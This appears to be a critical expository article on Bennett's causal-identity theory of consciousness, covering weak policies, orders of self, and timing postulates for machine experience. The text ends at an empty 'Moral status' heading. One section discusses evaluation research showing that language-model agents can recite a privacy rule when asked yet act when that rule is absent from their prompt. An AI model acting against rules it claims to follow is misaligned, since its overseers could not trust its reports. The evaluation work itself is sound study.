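# Michael Timothy Bennett's Causal-Identity Theory of Consciousness

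## The question and the formal language behind the theory

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, developed the causal-identity theory of consciousness to answer the question "why is anything conscious?" He argues that experience begins when an organism under pressure to survive learns to distinguish the effects of its own actions from everything else that happens to it. He calls what it learns a causal identity, a policy that marks events as coming from one particular source. He states the theory in a mathematical language of his own, and many of his claims about minds rely on results about learning that he derives in it.

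The word "conscious" has at least two meanings, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished. A system has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like to be that system, or to be in one of its states, as there is something it is like to smell coffee. It has access consciousness if information is available to it for reasoning and report. It is not obvious that the two must occur together. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) gives the example of a thermostat, which processes information when it detects heat, though presumably there is nothing it is like to be one. Much of what goes on in a human body presumably also happens without any experience.

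The hard problem of consciousness is the question of why some information processing comes with experience. Even a complete account of what a brain does seems to leave open why doing it feels like anything. The philosopher David Chalmers developed this point with the philosophical zombie, an imagined exact duplicate of a person that has no experience. If such a duplicate is possible, no account of function can fully explain consciousness. Bennett concludes that it is impossible.

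### From causality to the hard problem

Bennett published the core idea in 2023 in "Emergent Causality and the Foundation of Consciousness", a conference paper on how a learner can come to represent its own interventions in the world. It won an award at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence in Stockholm. In 2024 he released *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, a preprint written with Sean Welsh, an independent researcher, and Anna Ciaunica, who works in London and Lisbon. They presented it at two meetings on consciousness and have kept revising it; the sixth version is dated 5 March 2026. Bennett's doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), has thirteen chapters, most of them based on his earlier papers, and the examiners accepted it without corrections. He admits that he has not built a conscious machine.

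Bennett's project became more ambitious over time. In his thesis, he credits the 2023 paper with linking consciousness to intelligence through causality, and the 2024 preprint with the argument about the hard problem.

The stated aim has since become a little more modest, at least in the wording. In an earlier text of the preprint, Bennett and colleagues open with "We tackle the hard problem of consciousness" and propose to dissolve it by showing that experience is part of how an organism functions. They introduce their organism-first approach there with "If we are to dissolve the hard problem", which becomes "If we start with the embodied biological organism" in the sixth version. That version says that readers who accept that felt qualities are nothing more than patterns of valence (the attraction or repulsion that a state exerts on an organism) "might conclude" that the problem is gone.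 Both texts still call zombies impossible, however, and anyone who could show that for every conceivable world would have answered the hard problem or come very close, so the aim may have changed less than the wording suggests.

### Computational dualism and the stack

Bennett's formal language grew out of a criticism of AI theory. What a program does depends on the system that runs it. The effect of a word of machine code depends on how the designers built the processor, and the effect of Python code also depends on the interpreter. A general claim about how well software would behave, considered on its own, therefore leaves out part of what determines its behaviour. Bennett calls this mistake computational dualism because it resembles Descartes' separation of mind from body. It treats the software as the mind and ignores the interpreter through which the software interacts with the world.

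Bennett's main target is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed as an ideal of intelligence. AIXI favours the simplest model that fits its data, and it measures simplicity by the length of a program on some reference computer. If that computer is badly chosen, AIXI can perform terribly. Jan Leike and Hutter examined this problem and still held that AIXI is optimal if intelligence is measured with the same reference computer that AIXI uses. Bennett thinks this concedes his point, because the world does not supply a preferred computer. His objection seems sound against claims that software alone is objectively superior, but it is much weaker against claims about a program together with the machine that runs it.

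Bennett argues that shifting attention from software to hardware would only move the error down a level, because physics interprets hardware much as hardware interprets code. His replacement, Stack Theory, treats software, hardware, bodies and physics as layers, each interpreted by the one below. Nobody can know whether the stack has a bottom. Bennett wants claims that hold wherever the bottom lies, so he assumes only that there is an environment and that it has different states where things change or differ. He leaves open what a state contains.

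### The definitions, on a gate with three items

The nand gate, one of the thesis's toy examples, can illustrate all the definitions. It is a logic component with two inputs and one output, and the output is off only when both inputs are on.

A **state** is one complete way for the environment to be. A **program**, in Bennett's unusual sense, is a set of states; it is true in the states it contains and false in the others. For a working gate, let A be the set of states in which the first input is on, B the set in which the second input is on, and C the set in which the output is on. These three programs make up the gate's **vocabulary**, the finite set of distinctions that its body can physically make. Vocabularies are finite because a bounded system can hold only a finite amount of information, a result in physics called the Bekenstein bound.

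A **statement** is a set of items from the vocabulary that can all hold at once. The gate has seven: the empty statement, which rules nothing out; {A}, {B} and {C}; and the pairs {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. The full set {A, B, C} does not qualify because a working nand gate never has all three on at once. Statements are physical facts rather than descriptions of them, so a gate makes {A} true by having its first input on.

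The **extension** of a statement is the set of all statements that contain it, including itself. It lists what remains possible once the statement holds. The extension of {C} has three members, {C}, {A, C} and {B, C}, while the extension of {A, C} contains only {A, C}. **Weakness** is the size of the extension, so {C} is weaker than {A, C} and rules out less. The members of a statement's extension also supply the vocabulary for the layer above in the stack.

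The language so far has no notion of good or bad. A **task** adds one by pairing a set of inputs with the outputs that count as correct. The possible outputs are the extension of the inputs, and for an organism the correct ones are, roughly, those in which it stays alive and fit. A **policy** is a statement that constrains which outputs the body produces, and a correct policy allows all the correct outputs and no others. For example, if the gate's only input is {A}, the possible outputs are {A}, {A, B} and {A, C}. If only {A, C} is correct, the policies {A, C} and {C} are both correct, because each rules out the other two outputs.

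The known case doesn't distinguish between these two policies. An organism faces the same problem, because many policies fit the history it has survived and they differ only when something new happens. For Bennett, learning means using the known cases to choose a policy that will also be correct for the larger task they belong to.

### Why weak and not simple

Bennett recommends the weakest correct policy, under the motto "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary." AI theorists usually apply Ockham's razor by preferring the shortest correct policy. Both rules lead to {C} for the gate, since it is shorter and weaker than {A, C}. But a policy's length depends on which items the vocabulary contains. If the vocabulary also has a fourth item D, true when the first input and the output are both on, the narrow policy becomes {D}, which is as short as {C} but still more restrictive.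 In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), Bennett concludes more generally that complexity depends on the layer of abstraction, and that preferring simplicity is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning from few examples.

Bennett accepts that simple hypotheses often do well. He suggests that natural selection favours bodies in which weak constraints take short forms, much as someone who could keep only a hundred words would keep widely useful ones. Simplicity would then correlate with success without causing it.

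Weakness still depends partly on the vocabulary, though. Once D is in the gate's vocabulary, {D} and {A, C} hold in the same states, yet a literal count gives {D} an extension of four statements and {A, C} an extension of two. Bennett's proof that complexity is subjective treats such pairs as having the same extension. This works if extension means the states left open, but it fails under his own definition, which counts sets.

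The case for weakness is itself a counting argument. Let U be the set of unseen statements, those that the known inputs could never lead to. For the gate, U has four members: the empty statement, {B}, {C} and {B, C}. The larger task may add any selection of these to the correct outputs, and Bennett counts every selection as equally likely. A policy copes if its extension contains the whole selection. The chance that a policy π generalises is therefore

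2^|Ext(π) ∩ U| / 2^|U|

where the top line counts the selections that the policy can accommodate and the bottom line counts all of them. The policy {C} allows two of the four unseen statements, so its chance is 4/16. The policy {A, C} allows none of them and gets 1/16, for the one case in which nothing new comes up. As plain arithmetic, a policy that allowed three out of four would have a chance of 8/16, and a policy that allowed one would have 2/16. Every extra unseen statement doubles the chance. All correct policies agree about the known inputs, so any difference in weakness between them must lie in U, and the weakest comes out on top. (The researcher Nora Belrose found a miscount in an earlier version of this proof, which Bennett acknowledges and corrects.)

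The formula does not penalize a policy for allowing unseen outputs that turn out to be wrong. It also assumes a uniform prior, meaning that every possible task is equally likely. With a different prior, the number of selections no longer gives their probability, and what matters is whether a policy allows the statements that are likely to come up. If the 2/16 policy allows the one statement that nearly always comes up, and the 8/16 policy allows only the other three, the 2/16 policy does better. By this way of counting, a weaker policy is guaranteed to do at least as well under any prior only when it allows everything the stronger policy does and more, as {C} does compared with {A, C}.

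Bennett defends the uniform prior as the choice that assumes least. He adds that the world that formed a body has already shaped its vocabulary, so the prior needs no further preference. This is a reasonable default for a learner that knows nothing, but it is harder to justify for organisms, whose environments are full of regularities. The defence holds for them only if evolution has already encoded all the useful regularities in the vocabulary, which Bennett argues for but does not prove.

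### What the tests measured

In the thesis, Bennett also tested the two rules on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the answer, which gives sixteen correct strings per operation. Bennett gave a program 6, 10 or 14 of the sixteen, and it produced two policies written with "and", "or" and "not", one the weakest and one the shortest. The program then used each policy to restore a missing bit in all sixteen strings. A policy counted as generalising only if it recovered the complete set. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

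| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest policy: success rate | Shortest policy: success rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Addition | 10 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 2.1 |
| Addition | 14 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 2.8 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| Multiplication | 10 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 2.2 |

The thesis reports this result inconsistently. Bennett writes in the abstract that weak policies generalise at "110–500% the rate" of simple ones, but in a chapter summary that they outperform simple ones "by" 110–500%, which would mean 2.1 to 6 times the rate. The ratios run from 1.1 to 5, so the abstract is right.

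Both ends of the range, 1.1 and 5, are unreliable. The 1.1 compares 0.11 with 0.10, each with a 95% margin of about 0.04, so there is no detectable difference. The 5 is a ratio of two very small rates. The results in the middle of the table are more reliable, especially the one for addition with fourteen examples, where the gap is more than 0.4 and the margins are about 0.1. For addition, the advantage of weak policies shrank as examples became scarcer, although Bennett writes that it grows.

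Still, the proof did not guarantee this outcome, because addition and multiplication are not random draws from the space of all tasks. The result is therefore some evidence that weakness helps beyond the uniform prior, though it comes from two very small problems.

In the sixth version of the preprint, from 2026, Bennett and colleagues report a different kind of evidence, a simulation over randomly generated vocabularies. They scored each rule by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available choice. Choosing the weakest policy gave zero regret, while choosing the shortest description gave about 13.4 bits in one benchmark, an odds penalty of roughly 10,800 to one. But they scored both rules under what they call a natural ignorance prior, which favours no task in advance, and the proof predicts zero regret for weakness under that prior. The simulation measures how badly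 choosing the shortest description can do under that assumption, but it does not show whether the assumption holds where organisms evolved.

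## Causal identities and the three orders of self

Bennett's account of the self begins with a problem about cause and effect. *Emergent Causality and the Foundation of Consciousness* (Bennett, 2023) describes an observer who has seen Larry wear a raincoat only when it rained, and has seen rain only when Larry wore the raincoat. For this observer, the probability of rain given the coat is 1, but it doesn't follow that forcing Larry into the coat will make it rain. Larry normally puts the coat on because of the rain. If someone forces him to wear it, the coat no longer indicates anything about the weather. An organism that confused seeing Larry in the coat with forcing him into it would waste effort on useless actions.

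### From the do operator to a learned marker

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do operator to express the difference between seeing and doing. He writes do(coat) for the event that someone from outside the system puts the coat on Larry. In the example,

p(rain | coat) = 1, but p(rain | do(coat)) = p(rain)

so seeing the coat makes rain certain, while forcing it on Larry leaves the chance of rain unchanged.

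In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that an extra variable can replace the operator. Let F be true when the observer forces the coat on Larry. Then

p(rain | coat, F true) = p(rain), but p(rain | coat, F false) = 1

and ordinary probability gives the right answer in both cases. The person who intervenes is now part of the system. Bennett proved the same thing independently and added the credit to Dawid after publication.

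A scientist can supply F because he already divides the world into coats, weather and experimenters, but in Bennett's theory an organism can't start with those categories. Bennett's own contribution is to have the learner construct F. Researchers usually fix a set of variables and look for causal relations between them, whereas Bennett fixes one causal relation, valence, and lets the learner construct the objects that fit it. In his thesis, he gives the example that to know a dog has bitten him, he needs a policy that picks out the dog as the cause.

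Bennett argues that a learner which prefers weak policies must come to represent interventions wherever a task depends on them. Choosing the weakest correct policy gives the best chance of generalising, and an agent that confuses seeing with doing cannot make accurate inferences in an interactive setting. His formal language has no do operator, so the learner has to form this representation itself. Saying it "must" do so is a little too strong, because a policy with the best chance of generalising across all tasks can still fail on a particular one.

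### How the marker works

Bennett treats events as statements. Let {coat} be the observation that Larry has the coat on. When the learner forces it on him, {coat} still holds, but so does something else, such as the learner's own effort in pushing Larry's arms into the sleeves. The intervention is {coat, push}. Taking the observation away from it leaves

{coat, push} − {coat} = {push}

and {push} can mark who acted. This marker is a causal identity.

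Suppose the learner then pushes a door open, having earlier seen it open by itself. The observation is {door} and the intervention is {door, push}. A marker must be part of every intervention, and no observation may contain all of it. After the coat alone, both {push} and {coat, push} met these conditions. The door rules out {coat, push}, because this intervention does not include a coat, but {push} still qualifies. {push} is also the weaker marker, so a learner that preferred weak markers from the start would have chosen it after the coat and would not have needed to correct its choice.

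Weakness doesn't always settle the choice of marker. If the learner had also shouted at Larry, {push} and {shout} would each separate forcing from seeing, and neither contains the other. In the symposium paper *No Selves, No Consciousness*, Bennett (2026) proves that the weakest marker never contains a smaller one that would also work. Several markers can meet that condition, so the learner would have to push a door without shouting to find out which one keeps working.

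The same subtraction works for other agents. If Harvey puts the coat on Larry, the learner sees the coat together with signs of Harvey, and those signs can mark Harvey's interventions. Bennett and colleagues conclude that passive observation is only observing something else intervene. An organism needs to know who or what intervened.

All of this starts from episodes already sorted into interventions and observations. In the thesis, the sorting depends on whether the other party affected the learner, which the learner doesn't yet know. Presumably it finds out through consequences. A policy that treats a forced coat as a sign of rain will lead to mistakes that a policy responding differently to forced coats avoids. This is plausible, but the subtraction describes only the finished marker, not how the learner finds it.

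### When a marker forms

Bennett sets two preconditions for a causal identity. The **scale** precondition is that the organism's vocabulary can express the marker. If the learner could not register its own effort, the same statement would describe both forcing the coat on Larry and seeing him in it, and subtracting one from the other would leave nothing. The **incentive** precondition is that survival requires the marker.

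In the thesis, Bennett proves that an organism that prefers weak policies will learn a self of any order for which both preconditions hold. The proof depends mainly on the incentive precondition, which means that the organism must learn the marker to remain fit. The proof also assumes that the organism does remain fit, so it follows immediately that the organism learns the marker. The preference for weak policies affects only how much experience the organism needs to learn it.

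A learner of this kind forms a causal identity for anything that affects its goals, and it treats the weakest policy that would account for a thing's interventions as that thing's intent. In the 2023 paper, Bennett accepts that the learner will therefore ascribe intent to tools, mountains, the sea and the sun, whether or not they have any. He doesn't regard this as a defect, since a learner that ignored these influences would do worse, and he notes that people anthropomorphise in the same way.

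The learner may also mistakenly form several unconnected identities for itself, and ascribe different intentions to each, if its vocabulary has no item common to all its interventions.

### The first-order self

A first-order self is an organism's causal identity for its own actions. Bennett gives the example of a fly on someone's shoulder. The room moves relative to the fly both when the person moves and when the fly moves, and a fly that couldn't tell these apart would soon die. Biologists call sensory input caused by an animal's own movement reafference. Bennett equates the first-order self with the mechanism that separates this input from input caused by changes in the world.

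There is a simple argument that some such mechanism has to exist. Suppose an animal does better by responding differently to the same scene depending on whether it caused the scene. Its internal state must differ between the two cases, because identical states would produce identical actions. Bennett proves this as a theorem that holds for any mechanism. The theorem doesn't show that one marker covers everything the animal does. A fly could have unrelated signals for turning and walking.

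Bennett's definitions differ on which marker counts as the self. In his thesis, Bennett defines it as the strongest causal identity for all the interventions an organism could ever make, but in the 2026 version of the preprint, he and his colleagues define it as the weakest. If pushing and shouting accompanied everything the learner did, and nothing it merely observed, the strongest marker would be {push, shout} and the weakest would be either {push} or {shout}. The thesis version guarantees that an organism has at most one first-order self, because the strongest marker contains everything the interventions share. The later version allows ties, but it is better suited to an animal that knows only its own past, since a marker with fewer requirements is less likely to fail on the next action.

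Bennett and colleagues also give conditions under which the self is a fixed point of learning. A policy is viable if it keeps the organism alive. Suppose a self-marker s is itself viable and every viable policy implies it, meaning that every viable policy contains s. The extension of every viable policy then lies inside the extension of s, so no viable policy can be weaker than s. A learner that always prefers the weakest viable policy will therefore converge to s and stay there. They say this result "predicts the reafference we observe in living organisms".

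That description overstates the result. The theorem assumes that every viable policy implies the self-marker, but we still need an explanation of why survival should require one. It also makes the strong assumption that s is viable by itself, which means the marker alone would have to rule out every fatal output. A fly that knows it has moved doesn't thereby know where to find food or when to flee. If a real animal needs a policy that contains the marker and much more, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

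The simulation in *No Selves, No Consciousness* that compared the weakest policies with the shortest gives some support to choosing weak markers. In each random world, Bennett set up training data that fitted both the correct two-item policy and a single item that happened to accompany it. In a second version, he gave the unseen cases unequal probabilities, which the proof about weakness does not cover. Choosing the weakest policy fell short of the best choice by about 0.2 bits on average, and choosing the shortest fell short by about 7.3. The weakest policy was the best choice 92% of the time, and the shortest was the best choice 70% of the time. But Bennett drew the probabilities at random from a single distribution, so the test doesn't reproduce the regularities of a real habitat.

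### The second-order self

A second-order self is an organism's prediction of how another organism models it. If Alice's prediction of Bob includes what he expects of her, she has a second-order self with respect to Bob. She can have a different one for each person she deals with.

Bennett's main reason for thinking such selves matter comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who explained meaning through intention. To mean something by an utterance, Alice must intend Bob to believe it, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it because he recognises her intention. Suppose Alice wants Bob to know that it is raining. If she quietly opens a window so that he hears the rain, he learns this, but she hasn't told him anything. If she points at the window and looks at his coat, she relies on him to work out what she wants him to think.

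In Bennett's terms, Alice has to predict how Bob will interpret her behaviour, and Bob has to predict what Alice expects him to make of it. Both therefore need second-order selves. Members of the same species can use their own motives as a first guess at each other's. Bennett holds that this makes a second-order self easier to achieve but does not replace it. He also ties access consciousness to this kind of report.

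He supports the argument with a small game. A speaker has to send one bit, 0 or 1, to a listener who either reads signals literally or flips them. The two types are equally likely, and the speaker doesn't know which it faces. Whatever it sends, it will succeed at most half the time. But suppose the speaker can first send a test 0 and see how the listener reads it. A literal listener will read 0, and one that flips signals will read 1. The speaker can then choose its real signal to suit the listener and succeed every time.

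Bennett and colleagues call the information that the speaker gains "the smallest possible second order self". The proof shows that the speaker needs this information, but it doesn't show that the information amounts to a self. The speaker has learned one fact about how its signals come out at the other end, and a modem gets the same kind of information when it tests a line before sending data. The listener also applies a fixed rule without recognising any intention, so the game lacks what Grice thought essential to meaning. Either a second-order self is so slight that a modem can have one, or the game doesn't show that communication needs one.

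Bennett extended the game into a simulation. He gave the speaker an alphabet of several symbols and a list of possible decoders, each of which scrambled the symbols differently. A passive speaker assumed that the listener still used the decoder from training. Other speakers first sent two probes, chosen either at random or to learn as much as possible. An "oracle" knew the decoder from the start. In one setting the listener kept the same new decoder throughout, and in the other it drew a decoder from the list for each message.

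| Speaker | Success with a fixed decoder | Success with a changing decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.185 | 0.282 |
| Two random probes | 0.845 | 0.846 |
| Two informed probes | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Oracle | 0.961 | 0.959 |

The passive speaker stays near chance, which is between 0.125 and 0.25 depending on the size of the alphabet. It does somewhat better with a changing decoder because the listener sometimes happens to draw the one used in training. Two informed probes close nearly all of the gap to the oracle. However, the speaker had a complete list of decoders to choose from, which makes the problem much easier than understanding an unfamiliar person or animal.

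This simulation tests signalling and a companion simulation tests trust, but neither measures experience. Bennett says that his theorems do not give sufficient conditions for experience, and that "no consciousness" in the paper's title means no human-like consciousness.

Bennett concludes that an outside observer can mistake a mind's signal for noise if the observer has no hypothesis that decodes it correctly. Suppose the observer initially considers a mind and random noise equally likely, and every hypothesis about a mind that the observer can think of makes the signal at most a hundredth as likely as noise does. By Bayes' rule, the observer must then put the probability of a mind at no more than about 1%.

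### The third-order self

A third-order self adds another round of prediction. It is Alice's prediction of Bob's prediction of Alice's prediction of Bob's prediction of Alice. If Alice knows that Bob regards her as unreliable, and also considers whether he realises that she knows, she is using a third-order self.

In the thesis, Bennett says this ability is useful for elaborate social planning and deception, but that communication doesn't strictly require it. In the 2026 preprint, Bennett and colleagues also treat it as a narrative self, which lets an organism see itself as persisting over time and commit itself to future conduct. The definition doesn't mention time, so an organism could make all these nested predictions in a single moment, without any story about its past or future. The connection with narrative therefore needs further support.

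Bennett looks for that support in a trust game. Bob decides whether to trust Alice, and if he does, Alice can either cooperate or exploit him. She gains more by exploiting him. Bob can predict this, so he doesn't trust her, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A promise from Alice changes nothing, because she gives up nothing by making it and can still exploit him afterwards. But if she publicly gives up something of value to remove her option of exploiting him, Bob can safely trust her, and she gains as long as what she gives up is worth less to her than cooperation.

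Bennett calculated how often trust would arise across games with random payoffs. It never arose with silence or promises. With a binding commitment, the rate was 0.442 over one round and 0.950 over five. The rate rises because the commitment lowers Alice's payoff only once, while the benefits of cooperation grow with every round.

Promises fail here because every player in Alice's position would break them if they benefited from doing so. In a variant, Bennett included some players who always keep their promises and others who may lie. A promise then gives Bob some evidence about which type he faces. Promises alone produced trust at a rate of 0.633 in a single round, but binding did better from two rounds onward.

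Bennett ends his theorem about the game by claiming that making the binding commitment requires a third-order self. The game doesn't support this claim, because trust in it depends on having a way to commit, and an extra layer of self-modelling makes no difference. The first part of his theorem shows that without the binding option, trust does not arise however deeply the players model each other. With the option, Alice only has to predict that Bob will expect her to cooperate once she can't exploit him, and predicting his prediction of her takes only a second-order self. She may not need even that, since evolution or a designer could have built the habit of binding into her. Bob only has to see that she can no longer exploit him.

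The simulation can't fill the gap, because Bennett calculated its results from the payoffs and the available moves. In describing it, he says that a third-order self implies the ability to bind oneself, but his theorem needs the converse, that anything able to bind itself has a third-order self. One could defend the converse for animals, which have no contracts or escrow accounts, by arguing that an animal can bind itself only if it understands how others will interpret its commitment. That may well be true of people who make vows, but showing it would take evidence about how they commit themselves.

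## What the theory says about machines, their moral status and alignment

Bennett thinks a machine could have all three orders of self and still feel nothing. In his thesis, he imagines a machine built from balsa-wood cogs, shafts and rubber bands. Its builder enlarges it until it can learn and can tell its own actions from other events, as a fly does. The builder then teaches it to ask for food through a rubber-band speaker, and might give it a third-order self. Bennett finds it implausible that there is anything it is like to be this machine. He thinks it lacks a tapestry of valence, his name for the pattern of attraction and repulsion across the parts of a living body at one moment. In his theory, felt qualities such as hunger are patterns of this kind, and the first-order self feels them.

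### The recipe for a conscious machine

The thesis ends with five requirements:

1. The machine needs first-, second- and third-order selves.
2. It must adapt at a very low level of the stack, not only in its software.
3. It needs a "solid brain", with lasting connections that let its parts communicate synchronously. An ant colony is a "liquid brain", because its parts compute by moving around.
4. Its parts must control it from the bottom up, so that it can support a tapestry of valence.
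5. The whole tapestry must exist in a single state of the environment.

This list describes something like a human mind, not the minimum for experience, since Bennett thinks a first-order self alone is enough for houseflies to have experience. He wavers on whether the list is sufficient for consciousness. Early in the chapter he hopes it is, but calls this "less certain" than the necessity of the features. Near the end he says "with some certainty" that a machine built this way will be conscious.

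The adaptation requirement comes from a contrast between bodies and computers. In a body, cells adapt, the tissues they form adapt, and the animal learns as well. In a computer running a learning program, only the software changes, while the chip and its instruction set stay fixed. Bennett compares this to a bureaucracy in which only the highest levels can make decisions. The nand gate example shows why this might matter. The policy {C} passes three distinctions up to the next layer, one for each member of its extension, while {A, C} passes up only one. A rigid lower layer therefore limits what every layer above it can learn to distinguish, including the marker for a self.

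That is a good reason to expect delegated systems to adapt better, but a weaker reason to think experience depends on delegation. A fixed chip may still provide enough distinctions for a self, and Bennett's own balsa-wood machine has all three selves.

Bennett also holds that building a conscious machine and building artificial general intelligence are the same goal. His example is an artificial scientist, which needs a first-order self to reason about its experiments, second-order selves to explain its results, and a third-order self to judge which questions matter to people. By intelligence he means adapting with little data and little energy, so a system that did good science with large amounts of both would not refute him. But it would count against his further claim that a fully competent artificial scientist needs a different kind of hardware.

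### The Temporal Gap

A single-core processor can simulate a patch of tissue in which a thousand cells all respond to one another at once, but it has to compute and store each cell's next state in turn. It takes a thousand rounds to produce the state that the tissue reaches in one, and the simulated cells never all act together. Bennett describes a state computed this way as smeared across time, and he calls the question of whether this matters for consciousness the Temporal Gap.

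If a conscious state must exist in its entirety at one moment, as the strict standard requires, the simulation feels nothing. The looser standard allows the state to be spread over successive steps, so the simulation could be conscious. Bennett thinks the strict standard is more likely right, mainly because the looser one would allow the balsa-wood machine and swarms of ants to be conscious. He admits that our own world might be running one step at a time on some cosmic processor, and that nobody could tell from the inside, because a moment would still seem like a moment to us.

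Any machine that meets the strict standard also meets the looser one. Bennett therefore advises people who want to build a conscious machine to aim for the strict standard, and people who want to be sure of not building one to assume that the looser standard is enough. This advice covers only uncertainty about timing. If experience doesn't need delegation or a solid brain, a developer could avoid meeting even the looser standard and still build a machine that feels.

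The strict standard seems to allow a zombie, a computer that behaves like a conscious being but feels nothing. Bennett replies that the computer would use more data and energy, so it would not be a true duplicate. He hardly needs this reply, because Chalmers's zombie is a physical copy of a person, which a computer is not.

### Chord and Arpeggio

Bennett turns the two standards into precise postulates in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (2026). He treats a moment of experience as a statement with several ingredients, spread over a short window of time. **Arpeggio** requires each ingredient to hold at some instant in the window, while **Chord** requires an instant at which they all hold. Suppose the environment has three states, a, b and c. Ingredient p holds in a and c, and ingredient q holds in b and c. If the environment passes from a to b within the window, p and q each hold but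 never at the same instant, which satisfies Arpeggio but not Chord.

Bennett then defines an architecture's concurrency capacity as the largest number of contributors that can be active at one step. If a moment needs n contributors and the capacity is below n, the architecture can satisfy Arpeggio by activating them in turn, but it cannot satisfy Chord, which requires them all at once. Under Chord, a strictly sequential machine therefore cannot have any experience that needs two or more contributors.

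The application to real computers depends on what counts as an ingredient. Computers store their intermediate results, so once the processor has written the last of the thousand cell states to memory, all of them are present in one physical state. Bennett proves that the difference between the postulates disappears if every ingredient, once true, stays true until the window closes. He answers in the thesis that a stored value is inert until the processor interprets it, and he builds this assumption into his capacity theorem by counting only active contributors. Someone who thinks stored values can be part of a conscious state could accept the theorem and still reject what he says about sequential machines.

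Bennett's evidence for Chord itself comes from neuroscience. In masking experiments, which make a stimulus hard to notice, local brain activity is similar whether or not people see the stimulus, but distant areas synchronise when they do. In non-REM sleep, a magnetic pulse to the brain sets off a strong local response that doesn't spread. These findings count against the idea that scattered local activity is enough for consciousness. They are much weaker evidence about computers, because the brains in these studies were working in parallel whether or not the people were conscious. A faithful step-by-step simulation of a waking brain would show the same synchrony in simulated time, and we can't tell from these experiments whether it would feel anything.

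Bennett suggests building two systems that give identical reports, one parallel and one sequential, and checking whether experience accompanies co-instantiation (all the ingredients holding at once). Because the reports would be identical, researchers would need another way to detect experience, and he doesn't supply one. *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) later proposes a more practical test, in which researchers search detailed recordings for windows where every ingredient occurs but no instant contains them all. If an accepted marker of unified experience still appears in such a window, Chord is wrong for that marker.

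That preprint also adds to Chord the requirement that the ingredients influence one another within the window, which limits how large a mind can be. A signal has to travel out and back within the window's length, θ, so no required link can be longer than vθ/2, where v is the fastest signal speed. If every part communicates through a central hub, the two most distant parts are two links apart, so the diameter can be at most vθ. With signals at 10 metres per second and a window of 50 milliseconds, the maximum diameter is 0.5 metres, compared with about 0.15 metres for a human brain.

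An ant colony ten metres across does badly on this test, because a signal travelling at a centimetre per second takes about 1,000 seconds to cross it. Bennett says this is around 1,000 times longer than a window of milliseconds, but it is nearer a million times longer, which helps his case. He says in the abstract that Chord rules out ant colonies, but he is more careful in the body of the preprint, because slow features such as scent trails can last for hours and would allow a much longer window.

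Size is no obstacle for a language model in a data centre, since light crosses the building in under a microsecond. Bennett doubts the hardware's concurrency. He says it "may" activate far too few contributors at once, but he doesn't estimate how many it activates or how many a moment of experience would need. Data centres perform huge numbers of operations in parallel, so his theorem about strictly sequential machines does not settle their case. He also notes that real machines are not perfectly sequential at the physical level.

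The 2026 papers therefore clarify the Temporal Gap but do not resolve it. Bennett calls Chord his default working hypothesis and says the evidence does not prove it. *No Selves, No Consciousness* concerns the orders of self and does not address the timing question.

### Agents built on language models

The distinction between occurring and coinciding is also useful whatever one's view of consciousness. In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) applied it to agents that combine a language model with a scaffold of prompts, memory, document retrieval and tools. The model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to rebuild the agent's identity at each call.

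The method starts with a description of the agent, such as a name, a role and a privacy rule. The evaluator translates each item into a condition on the scaffold, such as certain words being in the prompt, and logs at every step which conditions hold. The log gives two scores. Weak persistence is the share of time windows in which each item is active at least once, and strong persistence is the share in which all the items are active at the same step. If the name is active only at one step, the role only at the next and the privacy rule only at a third, that window counts towards weak persistence but not strong persistence.

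Persistence is one of five measures. Identifiability measures how closely the active items match a reference, and continuity measures how gradually they change. Consistency measures whether the agent gives similar answers to a repeated question, and recovery measures how far corrections restore an identity that has drifted.

Perrier and Bennett conclude that recall tests can overrate these agents. An agent may state its privacy rule perfectly when a user asks about it, then choose an action when the rule is not in its prompt. Better retrieval can make the problem worse by bringing in competing fragments. Perrier and Bennett support these conclusions with proofs and constructed examples, and leave measurements on real agents to future work.

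The strong score doesn't quite capture the danger they describe. It counts a window as a success if the items coincide at any step, but a safety rule has to be active at the step where the agent acts. Evaluators could fix this by scoring only the decision steps.

The score is also weak evidence of physical co-instantiation. A single prompt containing the name, role and rule passes the test no matter how many operations the hardware needs to process it. Under Chord, a high strong score would be necessary but far from sufficient for the agent to experience such an identity.

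### A cleaning robot

A cleaning robot might subtract its own motion from its sensor readings. If it drives towards a wall at 30 centimetres per second and its sensor shows the wall approaching at 30, the difference is zero, so it treats the wall as still. If the sensor shows something approaching at 50, that object, perhaps a cat, is itself moving towards the robot at 20. The conclusions that follow are inferences from Bennett's definitions.

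The robot seems to have at least part of a first-order self. Its drive signal accompanies every movement it makes and is absent when it stands still and watches the cat, as a self-marker requires. Engineers installed this marker, whereas in the thesis Bennett ties experience to a self that an organism learns through attraction and repulsion. But he also says that the first-order self is partly hard-wired in all complex animals, so the robot can't be ruled out just because its marker was installed. A more serious limitation is that the marker covers driving and may not cover anything else the robot does.

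Valence is harder to find in the robot. It returns to its dock when its battery level falls below a threshold chosen by a designer, although this behavior looks like attraction. Bennett says that a computer could learn a causal identity for itself while pursuing a reward that people impose from above, but that this identity would lack bottom-up motivation and felt quality. By that standard, the robot has no tapestry of valence and no experience.

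*Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* makes the robot harder to exclude, because it lists conditions that Bennett calls sufficient for a conscious moment under Chord, and they don't include delegation or bottom-up control. For the simplest kind of moment, the conditions are that the system has a self-marker, its survival depends on telling self from non-self, and the ingredients coincide and interact in time. A robot that would fall down the stairs without its motion correction arguably meets the survival condition, and a small parallel circuit could meet the timing conditions. Bennett states the conditions for organisms, whose fitness he defines by natural selection. That may exclude the robot, but only because of its history, and the theory is supposed to explain experience by how a system works.

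### Moral status

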